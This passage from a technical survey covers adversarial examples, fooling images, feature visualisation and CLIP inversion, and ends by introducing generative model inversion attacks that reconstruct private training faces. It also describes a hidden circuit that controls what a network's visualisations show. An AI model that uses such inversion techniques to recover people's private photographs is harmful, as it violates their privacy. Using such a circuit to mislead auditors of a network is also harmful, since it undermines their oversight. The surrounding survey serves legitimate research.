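The boundary, where s = 0, is a line that slopes gently across the axis and stays close to the data. The point (1, 0) is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away from it. Moving that point straight across the boundary, to the same distance on the other side, gives about (0.98, −0.2), which the classifier labels "left". If people judge by x₁, they still see "right", so this small change is an adversarial perturbation. The point (0, 5) corresponds to a fooling image. It is far from every real input, but it scores 50, so the classifier labels it "right" with a probability within about 2 × 10⁻²² of 1.

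Changing the weights to (1, 0) would correct both errors. The point (1, 0) would then be a distance of 1 from the boundary, and (0, 5) would score 0, a probability of 50%. But the scores of the real inputs would stay the same, so the training data give no reason to prefer one pair of weights to the other. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and x₂ is always zero in training, so the second weight keeps its initial value. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually bring this one close to zero.

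### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin call a change like the one from (1, 0) to (1, 10) "boundary tilting". They measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two classes' averages, which is about 84 degrees here. For linear classifiers, they prove that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data don't vary leaves every label on the data unchanged but can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data.

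Real data vary at least a little in most directions, but where the variance is small, the boundary can tilt nearly as much as if there were none. In one of their examples, the data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in one direction and one-millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

Some tilt can be useful, because a direction with little variance may still carry information about the class. Tanay and Griffin consider tilt a problem only when it exceeds what the best accuracy requires. They attribute the excess to overfitting, and found that stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced it in linear classifiers.

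Their analysis concerns perturbations, but in the two-weight example the tilt also produces the confident label at (0, 5). Removing the tilt doesn't remove every such label. With weights (1, 0), the point (50, 5) still scores 50 because the score keeps growing along the axis beyond the last real input. A classifier can therefore have no adversarial perturbations near its data and still label inputs far from it with near certainty.

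### How much room there is off the manifold

In the example, only one direction leads away from the data, but for a photograph, thousands do. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) bases its explanation on the number of these directions, called the codimension, which is the ambient dimension minus the manifold's dimension. The paper considers a tube containing every point within ε of the manifold. A classifier resists every change of length ε or less only if it is right everywhere in the tube. The tube has the full dimension of the input space, so a classifier can be right on the whole manifold and wrong in much of the tube.

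Adversarial training uses altered copies of the training examples, so it covers a ball of radius ε around each one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls can fill very little of the tube. For N examples on a k-dimensional manifold in D dimensions, the share they fill is at most roughly

[2π / (D − k)]^(k/2) × ε^k N / V,

where V is the manifold's k-dimensional volume. Take a flat 20-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, with examples on a regular grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold itself. By their formula, the balls fill at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube. However, this only shows how little of the tube the training examples cover. Networks don't behave arbitrarily in the rest of it, or adversarial training would not help on new photographs, as it does.

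To test the effect of codimension, they drew 1,000 random points from each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, and added more and more coordinates that were zero for all the data. These coordinates correspond to x₂. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, remained almost perfectly accurate on the same altered points.

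They also measured the direction of the perturbations. With a codimension of 1, 88% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, and with a codimension of 500, 93% were. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In a plane, the direction perpendicular to a circle runs along its radius, which is also the shortest path to the other circle. With a codimension of 500, only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle, so more than 99.9% of random directions would also be within 10 degrees of perpendicular.

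### The dimpled manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain why a classifier may be wrong close to the data, but not how training brings the boundary there. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a mechanism in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the data as a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters on it. In their simulations, the boundary became a second sheet lying almost on top of the first, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. Shallow dimples in this second sheet take it just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.

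"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into a fast "clinging" phase, in which the decision boundary moves close to the manifold, and a slower "dimpling" phase, in which the boundary bends so that each example falls on the correct side. Both phases are visible in small networks trained on points from a line in a plane or a sheet in a cube. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the paper could measure only the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the two phases but doesn't show that the boundary has dimples.

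In this model, vast regions of "pseudo-images" lie above and below the sheet, which the network labels as cats, for example, although they do not look like cats. Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial examples are such pseudo-images. They come close to saying that perturbations and fooling images are the same failure at different distances from the data.

For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to the code give the directions along the manifold. They then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran attacks restricted to one set of directions or the other. The table gives the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part, and how far the restricted attacks had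 to move the image compared with an unrestricted attack.

| Dataset | Whole ÷ on-manifold part | Same ratio for a random direction | Distance, on-manifold attack | Distance, off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

Perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the estimated manifold, but so are random directions, and the ratio was higher than chance only on CIFAR-10. The distances add little evidence, because if the score is roughly linear near the image, restricting an attack to the manifold should lengthen the perturbation by about the ratio in the first column. So perturbations seem to point off the manifold because there are far more such directions, not because the networks are more sensitive to them. This supports the argument from codimension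 better than it supports the dimpled model, in which networks also develop especially steep scores perpendicular to the manifold.

The on-manifold parts looked meaningful. One opened the loops of an 8, making it more like a 2, and another turned a plane's surroundings blue, like the sea around a ship. But the estimate of the manifold is rough. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, although their reported squared error implies about 0.55. Even the smaller figure exceeds the length of a typical perturbation, about 0.3.

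### Images with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated their own images so that they didn't have to estimate the manifold. Each image in their Squiggles dataset shows a curve on 60 × 60 pixels, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a code of random numbers into 100 points on a curve, works out the true label from those points, and draws the picture. Each point has two coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

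A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million of these images, with no repeats, labelled 98.75% of the test images correctly. An attack that changed the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. The attack was then allowed to change only the code, so that every altered picture was a real squiggle, and the true label was recomputed each time. Distances in the code and in the pixels aren't comparable, so this test used nine sizes of change, and the most damaging one left the network with 94.8% accuracy. Confining the attack to the manifold therefore removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors.

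The errors that remained tended to be on hard images. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how little an image's code had to change before its true label changed. The smallest change they tried was enough for about 6% of all test images, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the on-manifold attack were also closer to the true boundary than typical images. The pixel attack, by contrast, worked on both easy and hard images.

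They then trained a network on images with random noise added to the pixels, which thickens the manifold in every direction. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84%. Noise would also help in the two-weight example. If x₂ varied at random in the training data, a large second weight would cause errors on that data, so training would reduce the weight.

This is strong evidence for the off-manifold account, at least for squiggles. Noise helped less at a higher resolution of 120 × 120 pixels, with accuracy of 88.52% under an attack that changed each pixel by a similar amount. Kindermans and Staats also point out that noise training was much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in earlier work. They didn't test static or other unrecognisable images.

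### Errors on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already compared attacks on and off the manifold. They knew the manifold for one of their datasets, FONTS, because a program makes its images by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then moving, shearing, scaling and rotating them. They had to estimate the manifold for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and did so in two ways. They measured how far an adversarial image had left the manifold by its distance from the flat space through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours. To create adversarial images on the manifold, they trained a separate generator for each class and an encoder that turns an image into a code, then searched for a small change to the code that made the classifier mislabel the generated image. Each generator draws only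 one class, so the new image should still belong to that class.

For ordinary adversarial images in FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The EMNIST results were similar, but chance explains much of this, because a random change to a 784-pixel image would have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional flat space.

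The searches with generators also produced adversarial images, although these were much harder to find. The changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, made sense to people.

The two kinds differed most clearly when Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the classifiers made fewer errors on the test set and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors found by a search. The two-weight example suggests why more data didn't help against ordinary attacks, since even a million more points on the horizontal axis would not constrain the second weight.

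### Concentric spheres

In high dimensions, a classifier can have on-manifold errors close to most of its data even if it makes no errors in testing. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then searched for errors from random points on the inner sphere, without leaving that sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

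Their bound explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error there is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area to the left. In 500 dimensions, an accuracy of 99% gives about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

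The off-manifold account can't explain these errors, since every altered point is still on its sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the training points covered the spheres too thinly, and that adversarial examples can occur even when a classifier is right on the whole manifold. The results don't conflict, since the spheres have 499 dimensions and a codimension of 1, while the circles have one dimension and a codimension of up to 500.

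Photographs are probably more like the circles in this respect. Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 13 and 26. In 20 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues' bound would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about half the sphere's radius at 99% accuracy. Their search found no errors when they trained the network in fewer than 100 dimensions. If the estimates of dimension are right, the bound therefore gives little reason to expect on-manifold errors within an imperceptible distance of a photograph.

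The spheres also show how a single fault can produce both errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes. This network is right on both spheres only if every α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside this range. A random point has a small coordinate along nearly every axis, so the faults cancel out.

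If one of the coefficients is 0.25, the ellipsoid extends to a radius of 2 along that axis. The network will then wrongly label the point where the axis meets the outer sphere as "inner", along with points beyond both spheres. Similarly, the ReLU network confidently labelled some points more than 2 from the centre as "inner" along directions in which the search had found errors. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned all 500 coefficients correctly.

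### Predictive features that people don't use

In the two-weight example, x₂ carries no information about the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the patterns altered by adversarial perturbations often do carry such information. On their view, photographs contain patterns that predict the class but people ignore or never notice. Networks use these "non-robust features" because doing so lowers the loss, and a small perturbation can change them.

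Their main evidence comes from training a network on pictures with wrong labels. Shamir and colleagues describe a version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Alter each training picture slightly, so that this network gives it the other label.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures only, using those other labels.

In the new training set, every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "guacamole", and vice versa. The new network still correctly labels many ordinary test pictures, including a significant fraction of the cats. If it had learned the features that people see, it would get these pictures wrong, so it must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned must also apply to unaltered photographs.

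Shamir and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. In the dimpled model, the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats down and the guacamole up, across the boundary. When the new network trains on the moved pictures with their new labels, it learns nearly the same boundary as the first. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing but do not compare the boundaries of two real networks.

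They regard the two explanations as complementary, and a change to the two-weight example supports this view. Suppose real inputs of the class "right" have x₂ = 0.05 and those of the class "left" have x₂ = −0.05. Each class now lies on its own horizontal line, so moving vertically leaves the manifold at a right angle, yet x₂ predicts the class perfectly. Increasing the second weight can now reduce the training loss. If that weight reaches 100, the point (1, 0.05) scores 6, and lowering x₂ by only 0.1 changes the score to −4. So a perturbation can lead off the manifold and also alter a feature that predicts the class. Measuring its angle to the manifold therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

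Non-robust features could also help explain fooling images. A search over pixels might fill an image with faint patterns that are typical of cats in photographs, without producing anything that looks like a cat. Other networks trained on the same photographs would respond to many of the same patterns. This would help explain why a second network often gave Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images the same label, but not why it was usually less confident.

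The theory also doesn't explain why confidence keeps rising when a pattern becomes much stronger than in any photograph. In the modified example, the point (0, 5) scores 500, although its x₂ is 100 times larger than that of any real input. Among real inputs, x₂ = 0.05 predicts "right", but this is no evidence of what x₂ = 5 predicts. Repeating the relabelling experiment with fooling images could test how much of each image consists of predictive features. If a new network trained only on static images and their assigned labels could recognise photographs, the static would have to contain features useful for real images.

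### Which errors share a cause

Measurements from 2026 support the view that many small perturbations lead off the manifold, but they don't show that all do. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a change altered the label. If the manifold has at most 26 dimensions near a photograph, those directions can't all run along it, and on average at least 48% of their squared length must come from components perpendicular to it. A few of the directions could still lie entirely within the manifold, including the one in which the boundary is closest.

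Salvatore and colleagues attribute both perturbations and fooling images to the high dimension of class regions. The two-weight example partly supports this. A large weight on something that barely varies in the data brings the boundary close to real inputs and gives high confidence to inputs farther away in the same direction. The spheres show that trained networks can have this fault, so at least some perturbations and fooling inputs have a common cause.

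But a classifier can have either error without the other. Multiplying the original score, x₁ + 10x₂, by exp(−25x₂²) makes the score at (0, 5) practically zero, so the probability there falls to about 50%. This factor is 1 on the horizontal axis, so the scores of real inputs don't change. It is positive everywhere, so the boundary doesn't move either, and the classifier still labels (1, −0.2) as "left". Lowering confidence far from the data therefore doesn't remove adversarial perturbations, just as straightening the boundary didn't remove the confident label at (50, 5).

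Fixing one failure in a real network may also leave the other in place. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. Yet Salvatore and colleagues generated images from a network with 43% robust accuracy, where an ordinary network would have close to zero, and all the images were still noise.

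On-manifold errors seem to be a separate problem. In the experiments with letters and squiggles, they behaved like ordinary mistakes on difficult examples, and more training data reduced them.

Excessive invariance is a different failure, in which the classifier ignores something that affects the true class. In the two-weight example, the second weight is zero although the true class depends on x₂. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell altered a handwritten 0 until, in their judgement, most people would call it an 8, but an adversarially trained network still labelled it 0 with 91% confidence.

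## Why does optimising pixels for a class produce noise?

Interpretability researchers also search for inputs that a network labels with confidence, hoping that the picture with the highest cat score will show what the network has learned about cats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that a plain search fails at this because the picture fills with noise and fine repeating patterns. Restricting the search can make the picture recognisable, but then it is unclear how much of it comes from the network and how much from the restriction.

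### The search and its objective

Researchers call the technique activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009 with hardly any restrictions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to generate an image representative of a chosen class. In its usual form, the search looks for the image x that maximises

S(x) − λR(x).

S is the score to raise, R is a regulariser (a penalty that is larger for unnatural images), and λ sets the penalty's weight. The search is ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from random noise and repeatedly moving the image a small step along the gradient of S − λR. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps.

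S can be a class's logit, its softmax probability, or the activation of a unit inside the network. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation is that a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. They also mention that the softmax may make the search harder.

The logarithm of p(x, cat) is log p(cat | x) + log p(x). A classifier provides only the first term. The regulariser is a rough substitute for the second, since it lowers the total for images that are unlikely to occur.

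### Where the fine patterns come from

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Shrinking a 224 × 224 picture to 28 × 28 keeps its broad shapes with 1/64 as many pixels, so the other 63/64 of the waves describe finer detail. A search that changed all the waves equally would therefore mostly change detail.

In photographs, the power of a wave (its squared amplitude) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of times the wave repeats across the picture. In a photograph 224 pixels wide with this spectrum, waves that repeat 56 to 112 times account for about a seventh of the power, compared with about three-quarters in white noise.

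Since fine waves are weak in photographs, training does little to limit the network's response to strong ones. Fine waves are like x₂ in the two-weight classifier, which could have a large weight because it barely varied in the data. A search can then raise the score quickly by adding fine patterns much stronger than those in any photograph.

The structure of convolutional networks makes this worse. Many of their layers move a pattern detector two pixels at a time. If the detector is three pixels wide, neighbouring positions overlap by one pixel, so along a row every second pixel affects two outputs and the rest affect only one. The gradient is then larger at alternate pixels, and repeated steps can build up a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think these layers and pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of values, are an important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully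 understand the patterns. Vision transformers also produce noise, but their patches don't overlap, so this mechanism can't explain it.

### Penalties, jitter and stored statistics

The simplest regulariser is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from mid-grey. It stops the search from making pixels extremely bright or dark. However, it penalises fine and broad waves of the same power equally, so it does little about the noise in particular.

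Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 224 × 224 image that is black on the left half and white on the right, only 224 pairs of neighbours differ, one in each row. In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, all 99,904 pairs differ. The two images have the same magnitude penalty, but the checkerboard's total variation is 446 times as large. Penalising total variation discourages real edges and textures, such as whiskers and fur, as well as noise. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback. According to Olah and colleagues' history of the field, Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced the total variation penalty in 2015.

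Jitter moves the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the search must find a picture that scores well in many positions. For a linear score w · x, averaging the score over random shifts is the same as blurring the weights. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, a shift of one pixel flips the sign of the score, and the average over even and odd shifts is zero. A broad shape keeps nearly the same score when it moves by a pixel. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Researchers also use random colour changes and added noise, and call all such changes augmentations.

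A fourth method uses information that the network already stores. Batch normalisation layers keep the mean and variance of each channel's activations from training, and ordinary photographs should roughly reproduce them. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, describe the penalty that a method called DeepInversion added in 2020:

R(x) = Σₖ ( ‖μₖ(x) − μ̂ₖ‖ + ‖σ²ₖ(x) − σ̂²ₖ‖ ).

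Here μₖ(x) and σ²ₖ(x) are the means and variances in layer k for the generated images, and μ̂ₖ and σ̂²ₖ are the stored values. This penalty is based on the training data rather than a general assumption that images are smooth. But the means and variances are computed across all positions in an image, so they do little to directly constrain how its parts are arranged. The method also requires batch normalisation, which rules out most vision transformers.

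Olah and colleagues also made the search adjust the strengths of the waves instead of pixel values. They scaled these strengths so that broad waves change in larger steps than fine ones. They made a similar correction for colours, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. This technique, called preconditioning, leaves the objective and the set of possible images unchanged but affects which high-scoring image the search reaches. The results looked much better and appeared sooner. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

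### Searching with CLIP

Researchers can use CLIP to search for a picture of anything they can describe in words, by maximising the picture's similarity to a caption. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which this similarity rises but the picture hardly changes. In the first, applying the fast gradient sign method to a photograph produced an almost identical image with a much higher score. The second started from a generated picture of a dog and searched for "A photo of a cat" by changing the generator's input code instead of the pixels. The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, in slightly different colours.

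They then averaged the similarity over random changes in colour, position and size, and over copies with a patch cut out. Maximising this average turned the dog into a white cat. This raised the ordinary similarity about as much as maximising it directly had, so the recoloured dog and the cat had about the same ordinary similarity. Maximising the ordinary similarity had not raised the average, however. These two examples show that the failure can happen, but not how often.

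Kazemi and colleagues combined several of these methods to search over pixels. They randomly changed the picture's angle, position, size and colours at each step, often added noise, and penalised total variation and large pixel values. They started with an image 64 pixels wide, enlarged it to 128 pixels after 900 steps and to 224 after 1,800, and stopped after 3,400.

Many of the results are recognisable, including a panda as a mad scientist and portraits of well-known actors. The search also reproduced a known weakness of CLIP, which often matches the words in a caption but not how they relate. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search produced a big kitten chasing a small dog.

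To examine bias, Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 images for "A successful student in university" and had another CLIP model classify them. It labelled 98 as men. They also generated 100 images from each of several celebrities' names and checked them with a filter for sexual content. For one actress, the filter flagged 94 images generated with OpenAI's original CLIP, and 43 and 53 generated with two models trained on public datasets. They conclude that the original CLIP's training data probably contained a lot of sexual content.

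The conclusion is plausible, but the filter and the second CLIP model are also networks, and may respond to patterns that people can't see. The filter also flagged all three images generated for "A beautiful landscape". The words closest to that caption in CLIP's vector space were harmless, but those closest to one of the images were mostly obscene or insulting. "Landscape" was not among them. This could come from the training data or be a side effect of the search. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that what they see in inverted images might not appear when people use CLIP normally.

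### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognisable pictures from CLIP by building the image out of layers. Each layer P_r is a grid of r × r colours, and the sizes range from 1 × 1, a single colour for the whole picture, to 224 × 224. The image is

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where "resize" stretches each layer to full size and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Each search takes 100 steps, and each step has four parts:

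1. Stretch the layers, add them up and apply tanh.
2. Make 32 copies of the picture, each with a random shift of up to 56 pixels in each direction and some random noise.
3. Compute the similarity between each copy and the caption with three CLIP models.
4. Compute the gradient of the average similarity with respect to every number in every layer, and change all the layers at once.

The largest layer could produce any image without the others, so the layers do not exclude noise. They change how fast different patterns grow, much like the preconditioning that Olah and colleagues used. If stretching a 28 × 28 layer copies each of its numbers to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the gradient for each number is the sum of the gradients for its 64 pixels. If all 64 would raise the score by becoming brighter, one step moves each of them 64 times as far through this layer as through the full-size layer. If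 half should become brighter and half darker, as in a checkerboard, the sum is zero and the layer doesn't change. Broad shapes therefore grow much faster than fine patterns. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of the method, and this calculation explains only part of why it works.

Fort and Whitaker compared their full method with simpler versions. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Adding shifts, random noise and two more CLIP models gave the picture some structure, and adding the layers made it coherent. One CLIP model was enough for good results, though three were slightly better. Fort and Whitaker could not identify why some CLIP models worked particularly badly.

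Their evidence is mostly example pictures. Four runs for "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gave four different but recognisable eruptions. They also generated images to match the vector of an existing picture instead of a caption. CLIP reduces the picture's 150,528 numbers to 512, yet the generated images kept the original's main objects, colours and style. They report no test with human judges and no standard score of image quality, and they acknowledge that quality varies between runs and captions. They also adjusted the captions, for example by subtracting the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep words from appearing in the picture.

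They make one statistical measurement, finding that the power spectrum of a generated image falls roughly as 1/f², as in photographs. This is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned, because the layers alone can produce such a spectrum. Adding up layers of random numbers with equal variance, each layer twice as wide as the last, gives a spectrum of about 1/f² without any network. With layers of every width from 1 to 224, the spectrum is closer to 1/f. An image can also have the spectrum of a photograph and show only cloud-like blotches.

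### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Feature visualisations usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does, and this extreme target might explain the noise. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) avoided extreme targets in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations for a real photograph at one chosen stage, a point between layers. They then started from white noise and changed the pixels until the activations at that stage nearly matched the photograph's. They call the result a model metamer. Later stages depend only on the chosen one, so their activations and the class scores match too.

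Feather and colleagues left out regularisers because these would hide differences between networks and people. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random training examples would match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. They then asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

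People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten vision networks, because these looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to the chance level of 1 in 16 at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture had the same problem. An image can therefore look like noise without having an extreme score. It can match a photograph in everything the network computes from a late stage onwards and still be unrecognisable to people.

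Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks in the main experiment were easier for people to recognise than those from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. People still could not fully recognise late-stage metamers from any network, even though having only 16 options made the task easier.

The degree of robustness mattered less than the kind of training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Salvatore and colleagues found a link between robustness and recognisable samples, but they searched for inputs that raised the probability of a class, without trying to match a photograph.

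Feather and colleagues also tested part of the checkerboard explanation. They modified AlexNet to blur its activations before each reduction in resolution, which prevents fine patterns from appearing as false coarse ones. Metamers from its middle stages became much easier to recognise, but those from the final stages hardly improved. The way networks reduce resolution therefore seems to cause some of the noise, but not most of the noise in metamers from the final stages.

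Adding a total variation penalty to the search on an ordinary AlexNet helped people recognise more of the metamers, but fewer than with adversarial training. Penalising images that aren't smooth can therefore improve the pictures without changing what the network ignores.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from ordinary networks. Across networks and stages, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some changes that both people and other networks are sensitive to. By contrast, many of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images also fooled a second network, perhaps because the images contained visible class features.

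### The network's knowledge or the regulariser's?

Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and similar networks contain much more knowledge of how to generate images than researchers had recognised. Feather and colleagues think regularisers hide how far the network differs from human perception by making visualisations look natural. Both views fit the results if the network and the regulariser contribute different things to the image.

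The layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis contain no information about volcanoes or Iceland, so that content must come from CLIP. But the same CLIP models gave high scores to noise, and Fort and Whitaker had to change the search to avoid it. CLIP can apparently distinguish a volcano from a city among natural-looking pictures, but its score does not reliably separate such pictures from noise. In terms of Bayes' rule, CLIP provides something like p(caption | x), and the layers and augmentations provide a rough p(x).

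One can estimate how much the network affects image quality by keeping the regulariser fixed and changing the network. Kazemi and colleagues did this with CLIP models that had the same architecture but different training data. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures gave much better images than models trained on 12 or 15 million. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the cause, but the regulariser can't explain the difference. The same argument applies to the CLIP models that worked badly for Fort and Whitaker.

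Even a recognisable picture may reveal little about how the network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They generated visualisations for its classes with Olah and colleagues' method, then compared the activations these produced in each layer with those for photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes.

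Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they expected the two to match in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

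This is good evidence that the search reaches a high class score by an unusual route, though it comes from only one network and one visualisation method. Drawings of cats would be a useful comparison, because people recognise them even though their lines and textures differ from those of photographs. If drawings also scored close to 0 in the middle layers, a low score would count less against the optimised images. Running the same test on images from Direct Ascent Synthesis would also reveal more about CLIP than looking at the images does.

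Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can choose what its visualisations show. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from a visualisation search. For photographs, the network behaved almost as before, with accuracy falling from 69.1% to 68.7%. For visualisations, its units responded to patterns they had chosen, such as the *Mona Lisa*. This matters when auditing a network that someone else built, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

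Finally, they proved that even a perfect search for the inputs with a unit's highest and lowest activations isn't enough to reliably predict its other activations. For any such unit in a neural network, another possible unit has the same two inputs and activation values but behaves very differently elsewhere. Without further information, no method can guarantee a better prediction for new inputs than guessing halfway between the two values. Even knowing that the unit is affine doesn't help if the input has more than one dimension. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about typical trained networks, but this isn't guaranteed.

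Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by other means. For example, Olah and colleagues visualised one unit and saw eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several visualisations that were required to differ. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better guess. Finally, they looked up the photographs that activated the unit most strongly. Most showed fur, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

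## Does a generator make the recovered image true to the class?

Searching over a generator's codes instead of over pixels restricts the result more tightly than a penalty does, because nearly every code should produce a realistic picture. Security researchers use this search in model inversion attacks, which try to recover private training data from a trained model. Usually the model is a network trained to identify the people in a set of private photographs, and an attacker who has the network but not the photographs tries to reconstruct one person's face.

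The earliest attacks of this kind used gradient descent on pixels and recovered blurry grey faces from shallow networks. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) explain that this search produces meaningless pixel patterns on deep networks. Zhang and colleagues introduced generative model inversion in 2020 to solve this problem.

### Searching the codes

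The attack has two stages. The attacker first collects public photographs of other people and trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of a generator, G, and a discriminator, D, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The attacker then keeps both fixed and searches for the code z that minimises

−log p(target | G(z)) + λ L_prior(z).

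The first term, the identity loss, is small when the network under attack classifies the generated face as the target person. The second term, the prior loss, penalises unrealistic faces, and λ sets its weight. For this term, Chen and colleagues use −log D(G(z)), where D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real. The generator and the prior loss stand in for p(x), which the network under attack doesn't compute.

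In the standard version, the attacker needs the network's weights to compute gradients and must know that the private pictures are faces. Researchers make sure that no one appears in both the public and private photographs, so the generator is not trained on pictures of the target.

A lot of selection can happen before the first gradient step. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) ran an attack called Plug & Play (PPA). They drew 2,000 random codes for each person, kept the 100 whose faces the network scored highest for that person, and improved each with 70 gradient steps.

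### What the generator does to the gradient

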